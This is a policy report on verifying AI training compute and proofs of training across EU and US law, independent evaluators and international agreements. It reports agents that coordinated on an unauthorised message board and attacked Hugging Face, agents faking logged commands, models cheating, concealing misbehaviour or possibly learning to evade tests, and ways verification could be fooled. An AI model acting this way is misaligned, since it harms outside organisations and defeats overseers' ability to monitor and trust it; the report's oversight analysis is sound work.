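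A whistleblower who knows the true token count could reveal a false figure that comparing estimates would miss. The study recommends protected channels for such reports, and the AI Office now has one. But an employee has to know the figure is false and be willing to take the risk of reporting it, so a regulator can't calculate how often false figures would be caught this way.

In 2025, Erben and colleagues judged that hardware-based monitoring of the kind Shavit proposed in 2023 could be highly effective, but that the technology was "not available yet". The Open-1B run came later, but their judgement still holds for frontier models, since nobody has published a working system at that scale.

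### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict or recall a model. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that the Commission can also fine a developer for refusing an information request.

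The AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It uses its formal powers when those talks are not enough.

The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in late August that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission had first used its powers that week, which supports this date. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, instead gives 1 September, probably confusing the date the requests were sent with the date they were publicly confirmed.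 The Commission confirmed them at its midday briefing on 1 September, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

More than 30 companies received requests, which covered security and copyright (GRIP, *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*). TIC's en la Web describes two tracks, one on the safety and security of the most advanced models and the other on copyright and transparency, especially at companies that had avoided voluntary talks or had not published the required summary of their training data. Mätzler adds that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties.

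In October, Virkkunen described questions put to OpenAI and Anthropic after their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office asked both companies about security, external evaluation and how they monitor people's use of their models, having found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. *More than 30 AI companies were covered* notes that the Commission had earlier declined to say whether the two companies were among the original 30 or more, so these may not be additional requests.

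None of these accounts mentions a request to verify training compute. The requests are not public, and some may have covered the documentation in Annex XI, which includes the compute figure. But officials emphasised security, incidents and copyright.

Staffing is also a constraint. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, or roughly one for each company that received a request, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*), but it would still need outside contractors and a large computing budget to replay even 1 percent of a frontier run.

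The threshold may change before anyone verifies a figure against it. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP because they expected too many models to exceed 10²⁵. Their forecasts for the period up to August 2026 ranged from 25 such models to about 2,000. The Commission made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026), but by April it had not committed to an update (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

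### Compute rules in the United States

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 created the first American reporting rule based on training compute. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Companies had to tell the federal government about such training and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

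The order also asked for information that could have helped officials check a developer's figure. Companies had to report the location and capacity of any cluster able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, and cloud providers were to identify foreign customers who trained highly capable models. But reaching 10²⁰ FLOP/s in BF16 takes about 101,000 H100s, and a much smaller cluster could carry out a reportable run. At 41 percent utilisation, the 16,384 chips in Meta's main configuration would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 174 days. For a run like that, the government might have had no cluster report to compare with the developer's figure.

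California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The law also covers developers that have started a run they intend to take past the threshold. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

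SB 53 does not require developers to report a compute figure. Each developer decides whether the law applies to it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but if a company wrongly decided that its model was below the threshold, state officials would have no compute estimate to check.

New York's legislature passed its own law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version combined the 10²⁶ threshold with a compute cost of more than $100 million, and also covered some models distilled from larger ones. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois has since adopted a similar framework, according to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026).

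| Rule | Compute threshold | Compute information the government receives |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | An estimate and its method from developers above the threshold; documentation from others on request |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for mainly biological data | Reports on covered training runs and very large clusters |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | No required figure |
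| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in compute costs | No required figure |

The Carnegie report is named after the approach SB 53 follows. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies gain powers to verify what the companies say about risks and safeguards. Most of these claims are about how models behave and what companies do to control them. A proof of training would address only a few of them, such as a claim that a company had removed certain data before training.

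Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that early decisions about which companies the law covers will shape for years how California manages AI risks. They also want the state to strengthen its system of outside evaluation, which is the aim of a separate California bill, SB 813. Mills reports that two U.S. senators introduced a bill in September to create a permanent federal AI Safety Board, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

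### Are self-reports enough?

Regulators in many fields rely on companies' own figures and punish those who lie. The case for doing the same with training compute has five premises:

1. Present rules use the figure to decide who has extra duties, and do not prohibit training above a certain size.
2. The largest developers are too far above the thresholds to deny it.
3. A developer near a threshold would save less by lying than it would risk in penalties.
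4. A false report has a reasonable chance of coming to light.
5. If it does not, the regulator can still act on the model's observed capabilities.

If all five hold, a proof of training would add cost without changing much.

The first premise is correct for the rules described above. A false figure lets a developer avoid some testing and disclosure, which is serious but can usually be corrected later. A treaty that banned large training runs would give developers a much stronger reason to cheat, and catching them after training might be too late.

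The second argument is also convincing. A developer that used 10²⁷ FLOP would have to understate its compute a hundredfold to fall below the EU threshold, and its spending on chips and its model's performance would make the discrepancy obvious. Relying on self-reports is therefore least risky for the largest training runs, which are regulators' main concern.

Penalties deter smaller companies less effectively. Lying is profitable on average if it saves more than the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. Suppose a company with €50 billion in turnover could save €30 million by avoiding the duties for systemic-risk models. Its maximum fine would be €1.5 billion, so a 2 percent chance of detection would be enough to deter it. A company with €100 million in turnover might save €3 million and face a maximum fine of €15 million, so deterring it would require a 20 percent chance of detection.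 These savings are invented, and the threat of a recall adds to the deterrent. However, smaller companies are also more likely to be near the threshold for these duties.

The fourth premise is the weakest. The false report of 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would pass a comparison of estimates, match the cloud provider's bill and produce no clear anomaly in the model's performance. The remaining ways to catch it are whistleblowers and leaks, which expose misconduct in other industries, but nobody knows how often they would expose this kind. A small team abroad might keep the secret for a long time if few people knew the token count.

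The last premise partly offsets this weakness in the EU, where the Commission can designate a model based on its capabilities. The Commission would probably notice a popular model that performed as well as others known to be above the threshold, but it would be less likely to notice a specialised model with few users. A unit of 36 people would also find it difficult to evaluate many such models. SB 53 lacks this alternative because it defines a frontier model by compute alone.

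For now, self-reporting seems adequate for sorting general-purpose models into regulatory classes. Some developers near the threshold could file false reports without being caught, but a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is unlikely to be far more dangerous than one trained with 0.9 × 10²⁵. A regulator with a limited budget would probably learn more by testing models than by verifying their training compute to within a few percent.

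The argument is less persuasive for training data. A company that trained on pirated books has a strong reason to hide it, since the damages in a copyright case could exceed the fine for a false answer. A regulator could not tell from a cloud provider's records or a model's benchmark scores which books the company used. The AI Act already requires a public summary of training data, and copyright was one of the two subjects of the first information requests. A data log like Liu and Sharma's could let a regulator check for the exact text of a book, if the developer had kept the log from the start of training.

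### Where a proof could fit into existing law

The Commission could begin using such evidence without an amendment to the AI Act. Article 53 already empowers it to specify how developers measure and calculate the figures in Annex XI, in particular training compute and energy use, with the aim of "comparable and verifiable documentation". The Commission could use this power to prescribe a standard record of training, although LexisNexis reports that energy reporting was among the subjects the Commission gave lower priority in 2026.

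A developer could also offer a proof voluntarily. Developers that do not follow an approved code of practice or a European standard may show compliance by "alternative adequate means", which the Commission then assesses. That wording does not exclude a proof of training, but without a published specification or accepted error rates, a developer could not be sure that the Commission would give it any weight.

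Article 91 might allow the Commission to ask for existing checkpoint hashes or training logs if it needs them to assess compliance. It is less clear that such a request could require a developer to create new records or preserve large checkpoints. Article 92 requires the Commission to set detailed rules for evaluations. These rules could let independent experts replay training, though a developer might object that access to a model does not include access to its training history.

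Timing is the main practical difficulty, because a useful record has to begin with the first training step. The duty to notify can help, since it applies as soon as a developer knows a model will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues think most developers know this at least a week before the main training run, once they have committed the chips and settled the configuration. The Commission's guidelines also encourage informal cooperation during training.

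The AI Office could therefore ask a willing developer to commit to its training specification when it notifies the Office, and to publish hashes of its checkpoints during the run. The Office wouldn't need to check these records immediately. If a dispute arose later, it could examine them as well as the developer's own estimate, provided the developer had also kept the checkpoints and data.

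## Whether evaluators and auditors use proofs of training

Independent evaluators often get access to frontier models before release, and sometimes to internal records. But as of early December 2026, none of the best-known evaluators appears to have published an independent check of how a developer trained a model. They test the model's behavior, read what the developer gives them, and mostly rely on the developer's account of the training.

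### What evaluators examine now

METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI systems work on their own, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. According to METR (2026), OpenAI gave it access to the final checkpoint, to a version without guardrails, and to the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire.

METR estimated the length of software tasks the model could complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. An evaluator that can't yet measure what a finished model can do has good reason to work on that before investigating how the model was trained.

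A developer's written answers can affect an evaluator's conclusions. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5 made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. But a false answer might have been hard to detect.

Other evaluators also focus on behaviour. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave four models simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company and tested whether they would sabotage safety research. The team could read the Anthropic models' full chain of thought but not GPT-5's. Apollo Research, which specialises in deceptive AI behaviour, tests for sabotage, deception and deliberate underperformance.

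Most outsiders get much less access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that at the end of 2025 most evaluators could use a model only as an ordinary customer would. They propose four levels of assurance for audits, with rough cost estimates that they call very uncertain:

| Level | Estimated cost | What auditors could establish about training |
|---|---|---|
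| 1 | $300,000 to $600,000 | Very little, because they largely accept the company's statements |
| 2 | $1 million or more | That the model they examined is the deployed one, but not whether there were undisclosed training runs |
| 3 | Several million dollars a year | Whether there were large undisclosed runs, if compute accounting is good enough |
| 4 | Several million dollars a year | Whether there were even fairly small hidden runs |

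Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and describe it as the peak of current practice. They consider level 3 very difficult today and level 4 infeasible. They call for funding research to reach those levels, including work on proof of training, which they urge the leading companies to pilot.

### An inquiry inside OpenAI

In its inquiry into a July hacking incident, METR examined a developer's records in unusual depth. OpenAI had been testing AI agents on a hacking benchmark. About 1,200 of the agents communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They examined about 1,300 transcripts with the help of AI and talked to nine OpenAI researchers.

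According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agreed scope covered neither how the behaviour arose in training nor earlier training incidents in which agents had used unauthorised message boards. The evaluators therefore knew of an important question about training but had agreed not to investigate it.

One of METR's methods would be useful in a training audit. To check whether OpenAI had provided nearly all the relevant transcripts, METR picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95 percent of the board's activity. An auditor could similarly pick training steps from network traffic and look for them in the developer's transcript. But OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts,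 so METR's check could have missed anything absent from both. In a training audit, the traffic data should come from someone other than the developer.

The inquiry also found that roughly 7 percent of the transcripts contained commands that agents had faked, so that the log showed one command while the computer ran another. If agents did this during reinforcement learning, an honest developer could unknowingly commit to a false record in a proof of training. A replay that used the saved responses would still match, so the verifier would have to rerun the logged commands to have a chance of noticing the discrepancy.

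### Is the tested model the one that was released?

Evaluators often test a model that isn't finished. Apollo tested "near-final" checkpoints of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list of testing periods compiled by miclchen, gives more examples. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had eight days in April with two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5. The UK institute received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before its launch. Any training after these tests could have changed the behaviour they measured.

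Without a proof of training, an evaluator can still check whether the weights changed by comparing a hash of the tested weights with a hash of the released ones. This works only if something reliable, such as hardware attestation or a proof of inference, links each hash to the model in use. Brundage and colleagues also mention methods for detecting changed weights from a model's answers alone, but say researchers need to study the limits of these methods more rigorously.

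If the weights did change, the easiest response is usually to repeat the tests on the new version. This works well for automated tests but not for tests that take human experts weeks. For those, a proof of training could help by showing what the developer did between the two versions.

It would also be much easier to check than a proof of a whole run. Take the preference training of Tülu 405B, which used about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, repeating all of it would take

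5 × 10²⁰ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 million chip-seconds, or about 350 GPU-hours.

This costs around $700 at $2 per GPU-hour. A verifier could replay every step, which would avoid the main weakness of random sampling. Holding the training state would take at least 51 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and repeatable software would increase the cost, but a well-equipped evaluator could manage both. A long stretch of reinforcement learning would cost far more to repeat.

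### Were the test questions in the training data?

A model that has seen the answers to a test will score too well on it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators use private or newly written tasks where possible, and test whether the model can reproduce details of a task before solving it.

Private tasks are much easier to use than a proof that a developer excluded certain data from training. Such a proof has to cover every training step and could still miss a paraphrased question. It also wouldn't help if the model found the answer on the web during the test, which OpenAI counts as contamination too.

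For new tasks, a commitment is enough. As in zkLLMPoT, the developer publishes a hash of the model's final weights before the evaluator writes the questions. The evaluator then only has to confirm that it is testing the committed weights.

However, new tasks are expensive to write, especially if each represents many hours of human work, so evaluators want to reuse them. Once an evaluator sends a private task to a developer's servers, the developer could use it to train a later model. A searchable training log like Liu and Sharma's could show whether the task's exact text was in the later model's training data. Random canary strings in the tasks might also reveal such training, but could not rule it out.

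### Was there a hidden phase of training?

METR found bad tendencies in GPT-5.6 Sol, including cheating and concealing misbehaviour, but considered it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported them. METR credited OpenAI for practices that included not training against the chain of thought. If training penalised a model for writing down bad intentions, the model might learn to hide them and still act on them.

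That practice amounts to a claim that a phase of training did not happen, and the access METR lists for this evaluation would not have been enough to check it. Testing the finished model doesn't settle this either. METR warns that if future models show far fewer bad tendencies, they may simply have learned to avoid detection. It says a traditional evaluation before release cannot rule this out, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

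Apollo Research reaches a similar conclusion about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. It argues that testing the final checkpoint will not be enough and proposes that outsiders assess training runs. They would examine intermediate checkpoints, the model's attempts during reinforcement learning, the tasks and reward signals, and the developer's response to warning signs. Apollo intends to carry out such assessments.

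A training-run assessment would check different things from a proof of training. An assessor could read a reinforcement learning task and notice that it rewards deception, which a cryptographic proof would not reveal. But the assessor also needs to know whether the developer has handed over all the tasks.

Suppose a run used 520 tasks equally often and the developer disclosed only 500. If the developer had committed to a record of every attempt, the assessor could select attempts at random and replay them. Checking 118 attempts would give a 99 percent chance of finding one from an undisclosed task. If the developer had concealed only one task, the same check would have a 20 percent chance of finding it.

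To prove that nobody trained against the chain of thought, the developer might show that no grader received it as input, a rule that a training specification could include. But a grader that sees only final answers can still affect the reasoning that leads to them, so the proof would not rule out that the model had learned something about concealment. The zero-knowledge blueprint also doesn't cover reinforcement learning yet, so the existing tools are weakest in an area where a proof would help evaluators most.

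### Access and payment

Evaluators depend on developers for their evidence. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says it understood the review to be about confidentiality and did not change its conclusions in response. But since OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

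The terms of the Hugging Face inquiry were similar. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI requested the inquiry. OpenAI also set the dates it covered, added one of its seven questions, and could redact non-public information. METR acknowledges that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting decisions, but it stands by the report's findings.

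METR took no payment for the inquiry but used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The credits paid for GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, even though some of the agents on the message board ran on the same model. In general, METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, but it accepts access to models and free use of them from companies.

The sum suggests that cost alone does not prevent a small replay. At $2 per GPU-hour, $400,000 buys 200,000 GPU-hours, enough to re-run about 0.03 percent of a 10²⁷ FLOP training run. If the developer had falsified 0.1 percent of a million steps, re-running that share would have a 25 percent chance of catching the falsification. The comparison is rough, since the credits probably cost OpenAI less than their list price. A replay on free computing time from the developer would raise a more serious conflict of interest, because the developer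 would control the machines used to check its claims.

Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies whose auditors failed to stop major frauds, as warnings about auditors that earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. A zero-knowledge proof would reduce this dependence because anyone could check it without being paid by the developer. But someone independent would still have to install the network tap and choose the secret seed.

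### What California's SB 813 says about methods

California Governor Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026 (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). SB 813, which covers who may certify AI auditors, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". AB 1405 requires a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which unregistered auditors may not audit the controls that companies need to comply with state law.

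SB 813 requires each applicant to propose the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methodologies it wants to use, and doesn't prescribe any itself, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A verifier could include proofs of training in its application, and the agency would have to decide whether the proposal showed enough expertise. The criteria refer to systems and models "in operation", which suggests testing finished products, though it does not exclude evidence about their training.

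The law also permits a verifier to accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Companies do not have to hire a verifier. An earlier version of the bill would have required the state to develop minimum safety standards, but lawmakers removed that provision in August, according to a statement by BSA, a software industry association.

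Companies still have some reason to commission an audit. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, a court may consider an audit done under a recognised standard, but the audit doesn't settle the case. A proof of training might be useful evidence in a dispute over whether a company used certain data. For most claims of harm, evidence about how the company tested and controlled the system would probably matter more.

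The state could make its criteria more specific later, since the agency must review them regularly and convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Designated verifiers must also report their methods each year, which would show whether any had started to check training.

### What researchers considered ready in May

The AViD workshop on 17 May paid particular attention to proving which version of a model is running. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, current methods can probably do this, and it has commercial value. For example, a developer could use it to detect tampering by its own employees. The commercial benefits of a proof of training are less obvious.

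Even for finished models, some methods are closer to use than others. Confidential computing, which relies on hardware attestation, is generally not yet suitable for the largest models. Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois described how zero-knowledge proofs have become much faster over the past two years, making real-time proofs for frontier models increasingly plausible in the coming years. Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that recomputes a model's answers despite small numerical differences between machines.

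The workshop left evidence about training, including the amount of compute used, to future research. Two groups discussed extending zero-knowledge proofs to training compute. The blueprint for frontier pre-training, which has not yet been implemented, appeared 17 days later.

Another question for future work was how to avoid replacing or modifying data-centre hardware. Mauricio Baker of RAND, a research organisation, proposed checks on what a chip holds in its memory. A verifier could ask questions that the chip can answer only if its memory contains the expected data, or demand proof that the operator has erased the memory. If an agreed workload filled nearly all the memory, it would leave little room for undeclared training.

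### Customers who outsource training

Companies that pay others to fine-tune a model have a more direct reason to want proof. Xia and colleagues point out that a provider could skip updates, use smaller batches or substitute a cheaper starting model. It could then deliver a working model with a plausible chart of falling losses, and the client would not know it had received less than it paid for.

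Some obstacles that regulators face are much smaller here. The client supplied the data and will receive the final weights, so it already has most of what a replay would reveal. It can also require record-keeping in the contract before the job starts. Fine-tuning runs are often short enough to repeat in full, and an especially worried client could give the same job to two providers and compare the results.

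Most clients can more cheaply test the delivered model on examples they kept back, and pay only if it performs well enough. In Xia and colleagues' trial, the audit took 40 percent as long as the training, even though it stopped at the first false step. If an audit also costs 40 percent as much as the training, a client that pays $10,000 for fine-tuning would pay $4,000 for the audit. If the client could lose only the $10,000 fee, the audit is worthwhile only if it has more than a 40 percent chance of preventing that loss. But if a faulty model could cause $1 million of damage, anything above 0.4 percent is enough.

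Demand is therefore most likely where a defect would be expensive and ordinary tests would miss it. For instance, a bank might worry about a backdoor. Replay could expose a backdoor that the provider added by departing from the agreed procedure, but not one already in the client's data. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude harmful data that the client and provider have committed to.

So far the case for this market rests mainly on incentives. ReplayAudit and Gensyn's Open-1B are demonstrations by the teams that built them, so they are weak evidence of how many customers would pay for such checks. Outsourced fine-tuning could still be useful for developing the method, because both sides can agree on the records in advance and a failed check would lead to a refund rather than a regulatory penalty.

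### Why evaluators make so little use of proofs

No evaluator has verified the full training of a frontier model. The immaturity of the tools is enough to explain this, but not the lack of demand for simpler evidence. OpenAI's playbook lists what an evaluation report should disclose, including the model, its settings, tools and safeguards, and the checks for contamination. The list doesn't include a hash of the tested weights or a record of later training, although either would help readers judge whether the results still apply.

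Nobody with authority over the evaluators asks for this evidence either. SB 813 lets applicants choose their methods, and the EU's rules don't mention replay. An evaluator with a week of access would have to skip some of its own tests to examine training records that no client or regulator had requested.

Evaluators also have a good reason to care more about a model's behaviour than its training. METR concentrated on capabilities in its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol because it thinks the limits of current models' capabilities do more than their alignment to reduce the risk of a catastrophic loss of control. If a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, its training history matters less. METR expects alignment to become more important as models improve, which would make evidence about training more valuable, particularly if models become better at recognising tests.

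Developers' reluctance may be harder to overcome. In its proposal, also published as *We need 3rd party training run assessments*, Apollo expects protecting trade secrets to be the main concern about access. It distinguishes information valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from secrets that fit in a few sentences, such as a new algorithm. Assessors can study bulk data on the developer's machines without being able to copy much of it. But they will remember an algorithm they have seen, so the usual protection for such secrets is a non-disclosure agreement.

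Zero-knowledge proofs could avoid some of these disclosures, but only for claims precise enough to write as constraints, such as a limit on compute. An assessor looking for tasks that accidentally reward deception still has to read the tasks. A proof cannot replace this access, but developers that allow it could add hashes and random replay with relatively little extra disclosure. Apollo's planned assessments are therefore a more likely starting point than a demand for a complete proof of training.

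## Proofs of training in plans to limit AI development

Evaluators often don't need a proof of training because they can test the finished model. Under an agreement to limit training, testing would usually come too late, since the parties want to stop anyone from making certain models. Several plans for such agreements include proofs of training, usually as one of many kinds of evidence.

### Why rivals need stronger evidence

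*Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* (Trager, 2025) distinguishes between developers who check systems they control and outsiders who check a system that someone else operates. A domestic regulator is an outsider, but it can demand documents, question employees and fine a company that lies. A state has none of these powers over developers in a rival state.

The rival government may even be helping its developers cheat. Cankaya's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its companies work together to break the agreement. It also assumes that the state checking them tries to use the inspections to steal weights, code and training data. A cloud provider's records would then not be independent evidence, and neither side could rely on a chip made by the other's industry. The design therefore contains no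 digital component that both sides have to trust.

Penalties are also weaker between states. A big enough fine can deter a large company even when the chance of detection is only 2 percent. But a state that catches another breaking an agreement may be able to do little except resume its own training. If a state's loss from getting caught is only 1.25 times what it hoped to gain, the chance of detection has to exceed 80 percent to deter it.

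False accusations are more dangerous too. Cankaya expects an agreement to collapse quickly if the verifier treats every technical fault as a violation, but a cheat could exploit a verifier that excuses every fault. The proposed system would screen millions of workloads a day. Even at one million checks a day, one false alarm per million would cause 365 disputes a year between the two states. They would need to agree in advance on an investigation procedure that reveals more at each stage and ends by deciding whether error or malice caused the failure.

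An agreement among companies to limit training is easier to enforce if they share a government, which can inspect them and hold them to a contract. The companies would still refuse to show their training records to competitors, so they would need an auditor they all trust or a proof that hides the details.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker, Kulp and colleagues drew on existing research and 18 expert interviews for *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They divide verification into four tasks:

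- confirm that declared models and their outputs came about as claimed;
- confirm that those models, their data and their code have the required properties, such as a low enough score on a test for dangerous abilities;
- explain all the computing done in known data centres;
- rule out hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips.

A proof of training mainly serves the first task. It can help with the second if the required property concerns training, such as a limit on compute. The plan has six layers, each of which could, if complete, verify compliance on its own.

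| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Make chips log their activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems and suppliers that the parties may not trust |
| Network taps | Compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors and replay | Re-run samples of declared work, and use sensors such as power meters to check that this work explains the total | Unsolved technical problems, and probably a need for separate trusted clusters |
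| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Look for inconsistencies in what employees say | Depends on how well they can lie |
| National intelligence | Gather evidence through informants, hacking and intercepted signals | Hard for third parties to verify |

Baker and colleagues put proof-of-learning in the third layer, which uses sensors to look for undeclared work that replay would miss. They also call for tests that can detect code and data designed to fool a partial replay.

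Using several layers of verification should make cheating much riskier. If three independent layers each had a 60 percent chance of detecting a violation, at least one would detect it 94 percent of the time. But some layers share weaknesses. Network taps and replay both need trusted clusters to analyse the evidence, so one successful attack on those clusters could defeat both. An employee who knew about the forbidden training run could still report it.

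Baker and colleagues think states could get some assurance from whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence with relatively little preparation. They expect that cheaters could get around the technical layers, which include proof of training, until research and infrastructure improve substantially. Proof of training is therefore among the less ready parts of the plan.

### The Oxford and MIRI plans

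The Oxford-led report by Harack and colleagues is more specific about timing. It estimates that a serious effort could make verification possible within a few years. It also proposes a "mutually verified data center", whose possible uses include replaying part of a training run.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to developing superintelligent AI, has published plans with different priorities. In a 2024 report, for example, Scher and Thiergart propose relying on physical access while most of the technical mechanisms are not ready. Under their plan, proofs of training would later make inspections less intrusive and allow more kinds of work to continue.

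Cankaya's 2026 system overview, also from MIRI, treats evidence about training as part of a more general record. It lists rules that the United States, China and others might agree on. One rule would require developers to lodge commitments to every checkpoint, and to the training data used between checkpoints, with at least one independent body. Other rules would require models to keep a readable chain of thought and allow only approved models to run.

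Knowing the total training compute would be little help in checking compliance with these rules. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies every forward pass, the hardware that ran it, and when it ran. The developer would keep this evidence, and the verifier could test random parts of it by replay, or by zero-knowledge proofs if those become practical.

Of the violations Cankaya considers, the hardest to detect is the secret use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert influence campaign. A system that could detect this by replay could also detect covert training, because training traffic would not match any approved workload. Verifying training would then need no separate monitoring system, although the replay software would have to handle training steps.

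Cankaya's design requirements are that deployment should take weeks or months and add less than 10 percent to the cost of the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1 percent. These requirements don't show how close the system is to use. The parts could in principle come from existing suppliers, but the design is a working draft, and Cankaya asks outside experts to find mistakes in it. The Amodo progress review is a better guide to the readiness of replay server security, which it rated as not on track.

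### Disclosing how companies use their compute

The AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios and policy proposals about advanced AI, wants companies to start with a broader kind of evidence, the audited reports on compute use that Lifland proposes. It calls these reports "verified compute allocation disclosures" and intends them to support "pacing", which means deliberately delaying the development of AI at a given level of capability.

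Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe the records that companies would keep. Every job would have an entry with its chip-hours, chip type and time window, plus details that depend on the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Further details in the log |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner, code, datasets, the agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents it started |
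| Answering customers | Account, model, number of tokens, and whether the output feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | Account, model, number of tokens, whether the output feeds into training, and any AI research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner, model, number of tokens, and the work it monitors |

The log would also include transcripts of what people and models wrote, unless the company had promised a user not to retain them.

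The company would then convert different chips into a common unit and classify each job, using AI and human reviewers. Work that improves a model's capabilities would count as capabilities research even if it also had safety benefits. In one example, 66 percent of a company's compute goes to improving capabilities, including 2 percent that serves customers but produces text for later training. Serving customers without reusing the text for training takes 19 percent, idle chips 7 percent, and misuse monitoring and other research 4 percent each.

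Dean and Larsen suggest publishing these figures every two weeks, together with the audit method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. The company would also describe perhaps 30 projects labelled as something other than capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If 10 percent of all compute labelled this way really went to capabilities research, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project 96 percent of the time. If 2 percent did, the chance would be 45 percent. Someone would still have to recognise from the company's description that the project was mislabelled.

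According to Lifland, auditors would have to verify that the compute they can see matches the claimed allocation, and that the company has no other compute. Dean and Larsen argue that measures beyond the basic method could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. They have not yet tested this on a company.

If the 6 percent refers to all of a company's compute, it leaves room for a large training run. Take a company with a million H100s, each averaging 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. In a year, 6 percent of them could perform

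60,000 × 3.15 × 10⁷ × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP,

about 20 times the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. The disclosures could therefore show that a company had moved most of its computing away from capabilities research, but could not enforce a strict limit on the size of a single run.

Replaying part of a logged job could expose a false entry for its code or data, but the auditor would still have to judge whether an accurately recorded experiment counted as capabilities research.

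Lifland also challenges the idea of limiting only training runs. If companies continue to improve their methods during a delay, they will have a stock of unused improvements when training resumes, which could cause a sudden jump in capabilities. Rivals could also steal the improvements before then. If Lifland is right, even a perfect proof that every run stayed below a compute cap would only verify compliance with a rule that slowed AI less than it appeared to. However, a cap on runs can be defined much more clearly than a limit on "capabilities research".

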